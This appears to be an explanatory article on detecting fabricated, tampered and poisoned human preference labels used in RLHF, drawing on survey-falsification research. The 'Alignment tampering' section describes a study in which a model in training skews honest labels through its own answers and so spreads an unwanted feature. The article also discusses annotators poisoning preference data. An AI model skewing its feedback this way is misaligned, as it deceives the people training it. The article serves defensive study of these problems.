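# Detecting fabricated or tampered human feedback in outsourced preference labeling

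## How preference labels are bought and used

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged better. AI labs, the companies that train language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these labels to teach a model what kind of answer people want. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Labs ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to recognize the better of two answers than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

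Labs buy many of these labels from data vendors, companies that recruit annotators (usually contractors), run the labeling and deliver the results. The lab receives a file of choices, but a recorded choice of A over B doesn't prove that anyone read both answers. An annotator in a hurry can click at random or ask a chatbot to choose. Someone with a motive can deliberately pick the worse answer, and someone with access to the file can change a choice after the annotator made it. Detecting fabricated or tampered feedback means finding such labels, or the accounts that produce them, without discarding the work of honest annotators who disagree with their colleagues.

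### What labs buy in 2026

Besides comparisons, labs now buy ratings, which score a single answer, and rubrics, which list the criteria a good answer must meet. A computer can check whether code runs but has no such test for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, so labs pay professionals to write rubrics for this kind of work. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these workers for *The Verge* and *New York Magazine*, in a report that 凤凰网 carried in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Some wrote rubrics, some graded other people's rubrics, and some used rubrics to judge a chatbot's answers. Buyers of these judgments, like buyers of comparisons, receive a verdict and have to trust that somebody actually reached it.

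Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, a vendor founded in 2023, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and described in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026).

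AI feedback has replaced some human labeling. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers against written principles and produces the preference labels itself (Toloka, *Claude models explained*). Where answers can be checked, as in mathematics, a program can mark the correct one as preferred. Model judges can also be more consistent than people. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers scored 900 chatbot responses. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the average human score at α = 0.583, where 1 is perfect agreement, while individual workers agreed with the average of their peers at 0.320.

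People still supply preference labels. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs it gives to workers on data platforms, and vendors such as HumanSignal still advertise the service to frontier labs (*For Frontier AI Labs*). According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI labels in the newest models is unknown outside the labs. Human comparisons also decide some evaluations. On OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, experts choose between a model's work and a human professional's (SemiAnalysis, *RL Environments and RL for Science*). A false label there would make the lab misjudge a model but wouldn't change the model itself.

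### The path of one comparison

For example, a prompt might come from a tenant who asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit. Answer A is short and careful, while answer B is longer and more confident.

Before annotators compare any responses, the lab and the vendor agree on instructions, which tend to be long and full of corner cases and priorities. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions themselves and answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. These instructions partly determine the labels. The researchers put helpfulness first during training but asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same honest annotator could prefer one response under the training instructions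 and the other under the evaluation instructions.

The vendor then decides who receives the comparison and how many people see it. In 2026 the lab and the annotators are often hidden from each other. Dzieza's interviewees knew their projects by code names and the lab only as "the client", and their contracts barred them from naming it even to coworkers. In early projects, researchers and annotators were in closer contact. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers talked with annotators over Slack and email for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of "helpful" and "harmless" comparisons, and that roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. The dataset grew to some 160,000 comparisons, so one bad annotator in that group could have accounted for thousands of labels.

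The annotator then reads the two answers and alone decides the label. The vendor can usually see more than that label. For example, Mercor's contractors work under software called Insightful, which logs their time to the second and prompts them to confirm they are still working if they stop typing for a few minutes. Much of what the annotator expresses never reaches training. The HH-RLHF interface recorded how strongly an annotator preferred an answer, but Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine answers at a time, then split each ranking into every possible pair, so one careless ranking of nine answers enters training as 36 labels.

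A reviewer may check the choice next. On the Mercor projects Dzieza describes, finished tasks go to other workers later in the process, and a screenwriter whose account Longreads excerpted recalls queuing on a 24-hour video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. If reviewers can overrule the annotator, a file that keeps only the final choice doesn't show who made it. Review is optional. Anthropic's researchers did not filter HH-RLHF annotators by the quality of their labels; they spot-checked the annotators' writing instead, because they expected good writers to be good judges.

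The vendor collects the labels and typically delivers them in weekly batches. Lambert estimates that a small contract costs about $500,000 over six weeks, and buyers can expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Before delivery, anyone at the vendor who can edit the database can change a label, and so can an intruder. After delivery, the lab's own engineers can also change labels, since they merge, filter and reformat the data before training. The annotator could quickly tell whether a record is right, but normally never sees it again.

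A lab does this with many vendors at once. At the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2026, a speaker named Cai said that each lab uses 20 to 30 vendors because labs don't trust any single vendor to maintain quality as volume grows. Spreading the work limits the damage one vendor can do and lets a lab compare vendors, but it also gives the lab a separate set of reviewers and databases to worry about for each vendor.

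### What a label does in training

In standard RLHF the labels first train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for turning strengths into odds of winning. If answer A has score *r*<sub>A</sub> and answer B has score *r*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that an annotator prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

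$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, which approaches 100% as A's score rises further above the other answer's. The formula can fit real choices closely. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model only on helpfulness labels and found that it very accurately predicted how often annotators would prefer one answer to another.

Suppose the reward model gives the careful answer about the deposit a score of 2.0 and the confident one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives a 0.818 probability that an annotator picks A. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss. For each label, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the recorded choice. If the recorded label is A, the loss is −ln 0.818, or 0.20. If someone has flipped the label to B, the loss is −ln 0.182, or 1.70.

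The flip adds 1.5 to the loss, which is exactly the difference between the two scores. A flip adds the score difference for any pair whose recorded winner the model scores higher. A false label also affects learning more than a true one, especially where the model was most confident. In this example, the true label pushes the scores apart with a gradient of 0.182, while the flipped one pushes them together with a gradient of 0.818, so at these scores it takes about four and a half true labels to cancel one false one.

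Scattered flips do less harm than this suggests, because they partly average out. If honest annotators would choose A 82% of the time and a random tenth of all labels gets flipped, the share for A falls to about 75%. The score difference that fits the data shrinks from 1.5 to 1.1, but A still scores higher. Flips that all favor one kind of answer can reverse the order for that kind of answer without changing the rest.

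After fitting the reward model, the lab trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip the separate reward model. DPO keeps the same formula and loss but replaces each score with a measure of how much more probable the answer is under the model being trained than under a frozen reference copy. Each label then directly raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, so a flipped label trains the language model to favor the less preferred answer.

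### Why there is no answer key

Most comparisons have no answer key that could be used to catch bad labels. The preferred answer is only the better of the two on offer, and both may be good or both wrong. Honest people can also disagree, and the Bradley-Terry formula allows for this. If everyone has an 82% chance of choosing A, two honest people will agree only 70% of the time.

Measured agreement on preference labels is low. In 2022, Anthropic reported that when its researchers labeled about 320 of the HH-RLHF comparisons, they agreed with the annotators around 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping. OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time in the same year. Ouyang and colleagues cite the same rate for researchers comparing summaries in an earlier project.

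Some of the disagreement in HH-RLHF may come from carelessness, since nobody filtered its annotators by label quality. But screened annotators also disagree. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, used 16 graduates who each had to get at least nine of ten easy comparisons right, and collected four labels per comparison. Agreement averaged 67%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across task types.

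Annotators disagree partly because "better" combines several questions. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators who gave a single overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% and 66.53%, which suggests that some disagreement comes from weighing the same qualities differently. Prompts can also be ambiguous, and people hold different values. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) uses this point to argue against treating all disagreement as error.

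People also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated in PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries. The median participant gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of those pairs. Some of the gaps may be reasonable, since the prompts were not identical, but a test that treats inconsistency as a sign of cheating would flag many ordinary people.

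In many datasets, a lab cannot measure agreement between annotators because each comparison has only one label. Most InstructGPT comparisons went to a single annotator "for cost reasons". Some public datasets have several labels per comparison, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four of them: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. A lab that wants several labels per comparison in its own data has to pay for each judgment two or more times.

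### How to score a test for cheating

Tests for fabrication are therefore probabilistic. If honest annotators disagree with a trusted judge 37% of the time, as in HH-RLHF, and someone who clicks at random disagrees 50% of the time, then the random clicker is only 1.35 times as likely as an honest annotator to disagree on any one comparison. Evidence has to build up over many comparisons, and even then the two groups' disagreement rates overlap.

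Two numbers measure how well a test handles the overlap: the share of fabricators it catches and the share of honest annotators it wrongly flags, called the false-positive rate. In a hypothetical group of six annotators, the four honest ones disagree with their colleagues on 25%, 31%, 36% and 44% of comparisons, and the two who fabricate their labels disagree on 41% and 52%. A vendor that flags everyone above 40% catches both fabricators but also flags one honest annotator, for a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising the cutoff to 50% lowers that rate to zero but misses one fabricator.

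The AUC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, is the chance that a randomly chosen fabricator ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest annotator. In an example with two fabricators and four honest annotators, the fabricator has the higher disagreement rate in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

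Most accusations of fabrication can be wrong even when a test has a low false-positive rate. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 annotators, 40 of whom fabricate labels, and its test catches 30 of the 40 with a false-positive rate of 5%. The test also flags 48 of the 960 honest annotators, so more than 60% of the 78 people flagged have done nothing wrong.

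## Honest disagreement, carelessness, fabrication, tampering and poisoning

Survey researchers have dealt with invented data since at least the 1940s, and their definition is a useful place to start. *Falsification in Surveys* (DeMatteis, Young and colleagues, 2020), a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) and the American Statistical Association, distinguishes fabricating data, which means making up all or part of a record, from falsifying it, which means willfully distorting it. The two are hard to separate in practice, so the report uses "falsification" for both. Both require a person to knowingly depart from the instructions, which rules out incompetence and sloppiness.

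*Interviewer falsification*, a University of Michigan glossary entry, covers interviewers who record answers the chosen respondent never gave, misreport whom they contacted, miscode an answer to avoid follow-up questions, or interview the wrong person to save effort.

An interviewer who does this invents other people's answers, which an annotator can't do because the annotator is the respondent. A survey company that doubts an interview can phone the household and ask whether it took place, but a lab that doubts a label can only ask the person it suspects. DeMatteis and colleagues also exclude misconduct by respondents from their definition, although these acts are the closest to what a cheating annotator does. They include the shortcuts people take to get through a questionnaire and outright fraud, such as completing a web survey several times to collect the payment.

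In other ways annotators are more like interviewers. They are paid to follow written instructions and usually know when they are breaking them. The concept of knowingly breaking instructions therefore applies to preference labels too, but the concept of a false report about a third person mostly doesn't.

### Three questions about a label

Three questions separate the ways a label can go wrong. Did the annotator make the judgment? Does the recorded label match that judgment? Did anyone mean to change the model in a way the lab hasn't agreed to? The lab's agreement matters because labs collect every preference label to change the model. An annotator who honestly prefers short answers, and hopes the next chatbot will be less wordy, is doing what the lab pays for.

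| | Did the annotator judge? | Does the record match? | Did someone mean to change the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest disagreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carelessness | Yes, but badly | Usually, apart from slips | No |
| Fabrication | No | There is nothing to match | Not necessarily |
| Tampering | Yes | No, someone changed it later | Not necessarily |
| Poisoning | Either | Either | Yes |

Poisoning overlaps with fabrication and tampering because it is defined by its purpose, while they are defined by the act. An annotator who invents labels to finish early is fabricating, and one who invents them to make the model recommend a certain brand is both fabricating and poisoning.

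The boundary between honest disagreement and carelessness is an old problem in annotation research. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as signal when it comes from people's beliefs and experience, and as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split the label into parts:

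$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here *Y* is the label that annotator *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t*, and μ is the true label. The other terms are errors that come from the difficulty of the item (β), the annotator's lasting tendencies (ρ), and passing conditions such as fatigue (σ). Someone without medical knowledge may misjudge a claim about vitamin D every time (ρ), while someone who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is may still mark that claim false when tired (σ). For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues let the true label differ from person to person, which suits most preference comparisons better. All of these terms describe someone trying to judge the item, so they fit random clicks poorly, since those don't depend on the true label.

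Confusing these categories can cost honest annotators their pay. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites research in which managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Widespread disagreement tends to suggest that the instructions were ambiguous, in which case the next group of annotators would have disagreed just as much.

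Intent is usually the hardest of the three questions to answer. DeMatteis and colleagues give the example of an interviewer whose list of household members omits one adult. The interviewer may have left the person out on purpose or failed to ask properly, or the respondent may have forgotten. One omission doesn't show which of these happened, but the same omission across many households more strongly suggests intent. A single preference label is even weaker evidence, since either choice could be honest.

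### Hard cases

Suppose an annotator works carefully all morning, gets tired, and clicks through the last 30 comparisons at random. Only those 30 labels are fabricated, because nobody made the judgments behind them. Fabrication is a property of labels rather than of people, and a test that gives each annotator one overall score will average the genuine labels with the fabricated ones.

If the tired annotator had read both answers and misjudged them, that would have been carelessness. Harvey and colleagues class both cases as "error", meaning the annotator didn't follow the instructions. The ten researchers they interviewed mostly thought of errors as good-faith mistakes caused by fatigue or shortcuts, such as judging a text's sentiment by its keywords. But there is also a large literature on workers who game the task.

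Shortcuts make fabrication harder to define. An annotator who always picks the longer answer without reading is responding to a real difference between the answers, but is still fabricating feedback because the lab asked which answer was better. This can do more harm than random clicking because the errors all favor longer answers. An annotator who reads the first two sentences of each answer and then chooses falls somewhere between fabrication and an honest comparison, and I doubt any definition will classify this case exactly.

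An annotator who asks a chatbot which answer is better and clicks its choice without reading has also fabricated the label. An annotator who reads both answers, asks the chatbot, and agrees with it is harder to classify, because that person did make a judgment, but not an independent one. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators produced more than 7,000 labels on subjective tasks under three conditions. Suggestions from a language model didn't make the annotators faster, but did make them more confident, and they adopted so many suggestions that the distribution of labels moved toward the model's own. Nothing suggests that these annotators were cheating, but a lab that wanted unaided human preferences would not have gotten them from these labels.

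Harvey and colleagues use "identity" for this kind of problem, in which a label is wrong for its purpose because of who or what produced it, whatever its content. The first question should therefore be whether the person the lab was paying for made the judgment.

The same qualification applies to a careful worker on a rented account. The worker reads both answers and chooses honestly, and the record is accurate except for the name. If the lab wanted an ordinary reader's opinion of the two answers about the tenant's deposit, the label may be as good as any other. But if the account belongs to an attorney and the lab paid for a legal opinion, the attorney never made the judgment it paid for. This worker may well pass tests of label quality, so the lab has to check who is using the account.

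A contractor who is angry about a pay cut might see that response A is better but pick B in protest. This is deliberate misreporting, and the closest equivalent in surveys is an interviewer miscoding an answer. It isn't fabrication, because the contractor made the judgment, or tampering, because nobody changed the label afterwards. The misreporting is also poisoning if the contractor wants to damage the model, however few labels are involved, but not if the aim is only to annoy a manager, even though the effect on the model is the same.

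Reversing every choice in protest would be easier to notice than clicking at random. Given the 63% agreement between annotators and Anthropic's researchers on HH-RLHF, an otherwise typical annotator who reversed every choice would agree with the researchers about 37% of the time. Random clicking would give an expected 50% agreement, which is half as far from the honest rate.

Finally, a bug in an export script might change an annotator's honest choice of A to B. This is better called accidental corruption than tampering, because nobody meant to change the label. The lab receives the same wrong label either way, and an honest annotator can look like a saboteur. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset whose ratings came from GPT-4 rather than from people. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of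 the examples, and only manual inspection revealed the bug, months after release.

### How stable honest labels are

Honest annotators sometimes change their answers, so a lab cannot reliably find false labels by asking the same annotator again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. Where the first preference had been slight, they did so in only 17 of 29 cases (58.6%), too few to rule out random choice. In the other 46 cases the rate was 74%. People would match their earlier choices 68% of the time overall if they picked their usual favorite 80% of the time on each occasion, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

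Researchers seldom measure whether annotators agree with themselves. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, reported doing so. One of their interviewees seemed never to have heard of the idea and asked, "Like, check over your own work?"

Wu tested whether people notice when someone replaces their choice. The method comes from psychology experiments on "choice blindness", in which participants chose between photographs of faces and then defended a choice they hadn't made. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and gave each of them 20 comparisons from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, Wu showed them a new page with one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 comparisons,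 that answer was the one the participant had rejected.

Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it appears to treat the swaps as 200 independent trials, although each person contributed four. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four swaps. About 34 would have done so if everyone had the same 9% chance of noticing each swap, so some people were better at noticing than others.

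Language models classified the participants' written reasons, and counted a swap as noticed only if the participant explicitly said that the answer shown was not the one they had picked. In 42 cases (21%), participants praised features of the answer they had rejected, as if they had chosen it. In 69 cases (34.5%), the reason fitted their original choice, even though they didn't report a swap. Another 71 reasons were too vague to trace to either answer. So people who didn't object hadn't always forgotten their choice, and the experiment is weaker evidence that they lacked preferences than it would seem from the 91%.

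Labs may not catch tampering by showing annotators their past choices, since most of Wu's participants accepted a false record of a choice they had made moments earlier. Professional annotators might do better, especially if they could see both answers. Wu notes that many annotation platforms keep both on screen, while the experiment showed only one.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, asked how much unstable judgments affect the final verdict. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For each person, they compared the variation in ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with the variation across random sets of that person's ratings. Removing highly inconsistent people flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also rated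 prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so filtering also made the group stricter.

It is less clear that the filter removed bad judgments. A theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, and a careful person who rates them differently will look inconsistent by this measure. In simulations that drew five raters at a time, using only the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, but using only the less consistent half flipped 11, so part of the change seems to come from using different people. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They also found that consistency varied continuously, with no separate cluster of bad annotators, which makes inconsistency harder to use as a test for cheating.

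Honest judgments might also drift in a shared direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that sustained stress changes what annotators reward. People who spend weeks on distressing material might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. If a fraction *f* of labels comes from annotators under such stress, and the stress raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall chance rises by *f*δ. With *f* at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47.

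That moves the fitted score difference by only about 0.12, but later training can amplify it. In the idealized case, the odds of producing the comforting answer grow by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. At λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Collecting more labels wouldn't remove this shift, because the errors all go in the same direction. But nobody has yet shown that the shift happens. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their idea as a hypothesis, with a plan for an audit that would check whether preferences change within a work session or as the share of distressing prompts rises. If preferences stayed stable after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis. Even if the shift is real, every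 label would be honest, so a consistent bias in the data isn't enough to show that someone poisoned it.

### Does a false label need a real preference behind it?

A skeptic could argue from these findings that a fabricated label is no different from a sincere one given by someone with no opinion, because both are noise. The reasoning is that a report is false only if it fails to match some fact. If a label reports a preference, and the annotator had none until the question came up, there is no fact for the label to contradict.

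Ghafouri and colleagues supply the premises for this claim but don't go that far themselves. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart, and the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued that people often build preferences on the spot. One participant in the PRISM dataset rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a chatbot's greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and it is hard to say which rating was the true one.

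Fabrication concerns how a label was produced. Blood pressure changes from minute to minute, but a nurse who writes down 120 over 80 without using the cuff has invented the reading, even if the cuff would have given the same numbers. Similarly, submitting a label implies that the annotator considered the two answers and chose one. Whether they did so doesn't depend on whether they would make the same choice another day. Tampering doesn't depend on stable preferences either. If the annotator chose A on Monday and somebody later changed the file to B, the file no longer records the choice the annotator made.

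Where honest annotators would split evenly, random clicks produce the same pattern as sincere choices, and no test that looks only at those labels can separate them. Evidence would have to come from the process, such as the time spent on each comparison. Fabrication also does little harm on such comparisons. It does harm where honest annotators would clearly favor one response, because random clicks split evenly there too.

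Stability is also a matter of degree. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They want to distinguish this from a response with no preference behind it, and from one that depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers.

An annotator who reads both answers and finds them equally good still has to pick one if the form has no option for a tie. The pick is random, but the annotator did the work and reached a verdict that the form couldn't record. An "about the same" button, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* included, fixes this fault in the form.

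### Alignment tampering

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, use the term "alignment tampering" for cases where the model in training skews the preference data through the answers it produces. Unlike label tampering, this doesn't involve changing any labels. Labs often collect comparisons between a model's own answers. If the better answers also tend to share some unwanted feature, honest annotators will keep choosing answers with that feature, and the labels don't record the reasons for their choices.

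To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a small model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1, standing in for human annotators, then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.21% of the resulting comparisons, the preferred answer contained the word and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. A survey of people gave similar figures, 36.05% and 1.31%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word 79.4% of the time, but a reward model trained on the labels gave the one with the word a higher score in 76.9% of such pairs. After further training, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19.4% to 100%.

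Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and the unwanted word on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often such links arise naturally. If an outsider planted such a link to promote a product, that would be poisoning through the answers, even though every label was honest. Checking the annotators or comparing the file with their original choices would not reveal it. The lab would have to examine the answers themselves, and Hahm and colleagues propose a detection method that looks for a model whose biased answers are consistently better than its unbiased ones.

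## How survey researchers catch invented interviews

Invented labels come from dishonest people, unlike the skewed labels in alignment tampering, and survey organizations have decades of practice at finding people who invent data. Their methods begin with a guess about motive. Schwanhäuser, Sakshaug and Kosyakova (2022), in *How to Catch a Falsifier*, assume that a cheating interviewer wants to earn the most money for the least time and effort, and to avoid notice. Such an interviewer saves effort by keeping interviews short and choosing answers that trigger no follow-up questions, and avoids notice by giving cautious, complete and rather ordinary answers.

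The easiest way to invent an interview is to pick answers at random, but this soon produces impossible combinations, such as a respondent who has no children but has a daughter in school. More careful falsifiers imagine a typical student or homemaker and answer as that person might. *Detecting Interviewer Falsification in Surveys* (Schwanhäuser, 2024), a doctoral dissertation that reviews cases from around the world, reports that falsifiers often estimate population averages well but fail to reproduce how answers to many questions vary together. In one German case, a falsification rate of 0.6% to 4.7% was enough to make regression results misleading.

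Most of the surveys in that review reported fabrication rates between less than 1% and 10%, though these include only detected and documented cases. A few had far higher rates. In a small household survey in several Eurasian countries in 2007 and 2008, interviewers probably invented every interview.

### Recontact and monitoring

The most direct check is to contact some of the people an interviewer claims to have interviewed. The survey office asks them whether the interview took place, how long it lasted and who lives in the household, then repeats a few of the original questions. Respondents sometimes forget the visit, though, which can bring an honest interviewer under suspicion.

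Recontacting every respondent costs too much, and a small random sample often misses an interviewer who invented only a few interviews. Suppose an interviewer hands in 32 interviews and the office recontacts three of the respondents at random. The sample has an 89% chance of including at least one invented interview if the interviewer made up 16, but only a 26% chance if the interviewer made up three.

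Offices therefore focus their recontacts on interviewers whose data already look odd, and they use statistical tests mainly to find those interviewers. A test alone can't prove fabrication. Schwanhäuser and colleagues warn that deleting suspicious interviews before confirming that they were fabricated could seriously bias a survey.

Monitoring is easiest in telephone surveys, where supervisors in a call center can listen live, and fabrication is much less likely there. Supervisors can't watch interviewers who visit homes, but the interviewers' laptops can record parts of the interview. A recording with only one voice would suggest that the interview was invented. However, survey offices need the respondent's consent to record, so the interviewer also knows about the recording. GPS coordinates and photographs can help show whether the interviewer went to the address. Offices with access to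 population registers can also compare the reported age and sex with the official record.

### Patterns in the answers

Researchers use several kinds of statistical test. In outlier analysis, they compare each interviewer's results with the average or search for rare combinations of answers. In duplicate analysis, they search for records that are identical or nearly so. In a third approach, they predict how falsifiers will behave and measure that behavior with falsification indicators, which are numbers computed for each interview and then averaged for each interviewer. Researchers decide in advance whether a high or a low value of each indicator is suspicious, whereas an outlier can be unusual in any direction.

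| What the indicator measures | Expected in invented interviews | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Length of interview | Shorter | Asking questions takes time |
| Filter questions | Fewer answers that lead to follow-ups | Follow-ups are extra work |
| Rating scales | More middle answers, fewer extreme ones | Extreme answers risk contradictions |
| Closed questions left blank | Fewer | A complete form attracts less attention |
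| "Other, please specify" | Chosen less often | Somebody has to make up the text |
| Income and working hours | Fewer round numbers | Real people often give approximate figures |
| Telephone numbers and emails | More often missing | The office could use them to check |
| Interviewer's own rating of the interview | More favorable | A pleasant interview raises no questions |

Some of these predictions are the opposite of what carelessness would produce. Bored respondents skip questions, but a falsifier answers nearly all the closed questions. So a set of interviews with unusually few missing answers can be a warning sign.

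Another indicator uses Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many naturally occurring numbers. The expected share of numbers that start with digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), or 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. People who make up numbers rarely match this distribution. Real survey answers don't always match it either, because respondents round and some quantities fall in a narrow range. Comparing an interviewer's first digits with those of other interviewers therefore matters more than checking their fit to the formula.

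### Three falsifiers among 98 interviewers

Researchers can rarely test these indicators on real data in which they know who cheated. Schwanhäuser and colleagues had such data from the first wave of a German survey of refugees, for which 98 interviewers completed 4,816 individual interviews and 3,554 shorter household interviews in 2016. Routine checks led the survey organization to one interviewer, F1, who had invented all 289 of her individual interviews, more than any other interviewer had submitted. Her response rate was 85.8%, compared with 48.4% for the honest interviewers.

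Further investigation identified two more falsifiers, F2 and F3, who had submitted 46 and 16 individual interviews respectively. Both began inventing complete interviews only in the second half of the fieldwork, and nobody could establish how many they invented. The study therefore counts all the individual interviews from the three falsifiers as falsified, which makes 351, or 7.3% of the total, although some of the 62 from F2 and F3 were probably real.

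The researchers computed 32 indicators for each interviewer, 21 from the individual interviews and 11 from the household ones. They then combined them into a single score, which they call the meta-indicator. For interviewer *i* and indicator *k*, the first step is to standardize the value:

$$z_{ik} = \frac{x_{ik} - \bar{x}_k}{s_k}$$

Here *x* is the interviewer's value, x̄ is the average across all interviewers and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely interviewers differ. The formula puts minutes and percentages on the same scale. The second step reverses the sign wherever a low value is suspicious, so that positive numbers always point toward fabrication. The third step adds up each interviewer's results, and the last flags anyone whose total is far above the average total.

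Suppose a hypothetical interviewer is scored on three indicators. Interviews average 60 minutes across the staff, with a standard deviation of 10, and this interviewer's average 35, which gives −2.5, or +2.5 after the reversal. The interviewer also records many middle answers (+1.5) but leaves slightly more questions blank than colleagues do (−0.5), for a total of 3.5. If the three indicators are unrelated, totals have a standard deviation of √3, or 1.73, so this interviewer is 2.02 standard deviations above the average and would be flagged at a cutoff of 2 but not at 2.25.

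The score weights all 32 indicators equally, which keeps it simple but counts some habits several times. For example, eight of the indicators measure how often people gave middle or extreme answers on rating scales.

The other main method, Ward clustering, sorts interviewers into groups instead of scoring them. It treats the 32 standardized values as coordinates, so that similar interviewers lie close together. Each interviewer starts in a separate group, and every step merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between interviewers and their group's center. Somebody has to decide when to stop merging and then inspect the groups to see which looks suspicious.

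The number of groups mattered here. One standard criterion favored two groups, of 68 and 30 interviewers, and another favored four, of 26, 42, 25 and 5. The researchers chose four because they expected falsifiers to be a minority. The group of five contained all three falsifiers and two honest interviewers. With two groups, the suspicious group would have had 30 interviewers, 27 of them honest.

Schwanhäuser and colleagues also tried single-linkage clustering, which merges groups according to their closest members and isolates outliers well. The methods performed similarly, except at the strictest cutoff.

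| Method | Falsifiers caught, of 3 | Honest interviewers flagged, of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ward clustering, four groups | 3 | 2 |
| Single-linkage clustering | 3 | 3 |
| Meta-indicator, cutoff 1.75 | 3 | 2 |
| Meta-indicator, cutoff 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Meta-indicator, cutoff 2.25 | 1 | 2 |

The paper prints a miss rate of 40% for the last row, which is impossible with three falsifiers. Missing two of the three is a rate of 67%, which is consistent with the paper's overall accuracy of 95.9% at the same cutoff.

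Ward clustering and the meta-indicator flagged the same two honest interviewers, each of whom had done fewer than five interviews. An average over so few interviews depends heavily on who happened to be interviewed. Other things being equal, the average of four interviews varies 8.5 times as much by chance as the average of 289. At the 2.25 cutoff, both honest interviewers were still flagged, but F1, who had invented everything, no longer was. A minimum number of interviews, or a score that adjusts for workload, would probably have helped more than a different cutoff.

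F1 and F2 scored close to the cutoff even when it was set at 2. When the researchers repeated the analysis, leaving out one indicator at a time, the meta-indicator sometimes missed F1 or F2 at that cutoff. For instance, it missed F1 when they left out the interviewer's own ratings. At 1.75 it caught all three every time, as did both kinds of clustering. The researchers recommend a lenient cutoff, which makes sense if the next step is to recontact respondents rather than dismiss the interviewer.

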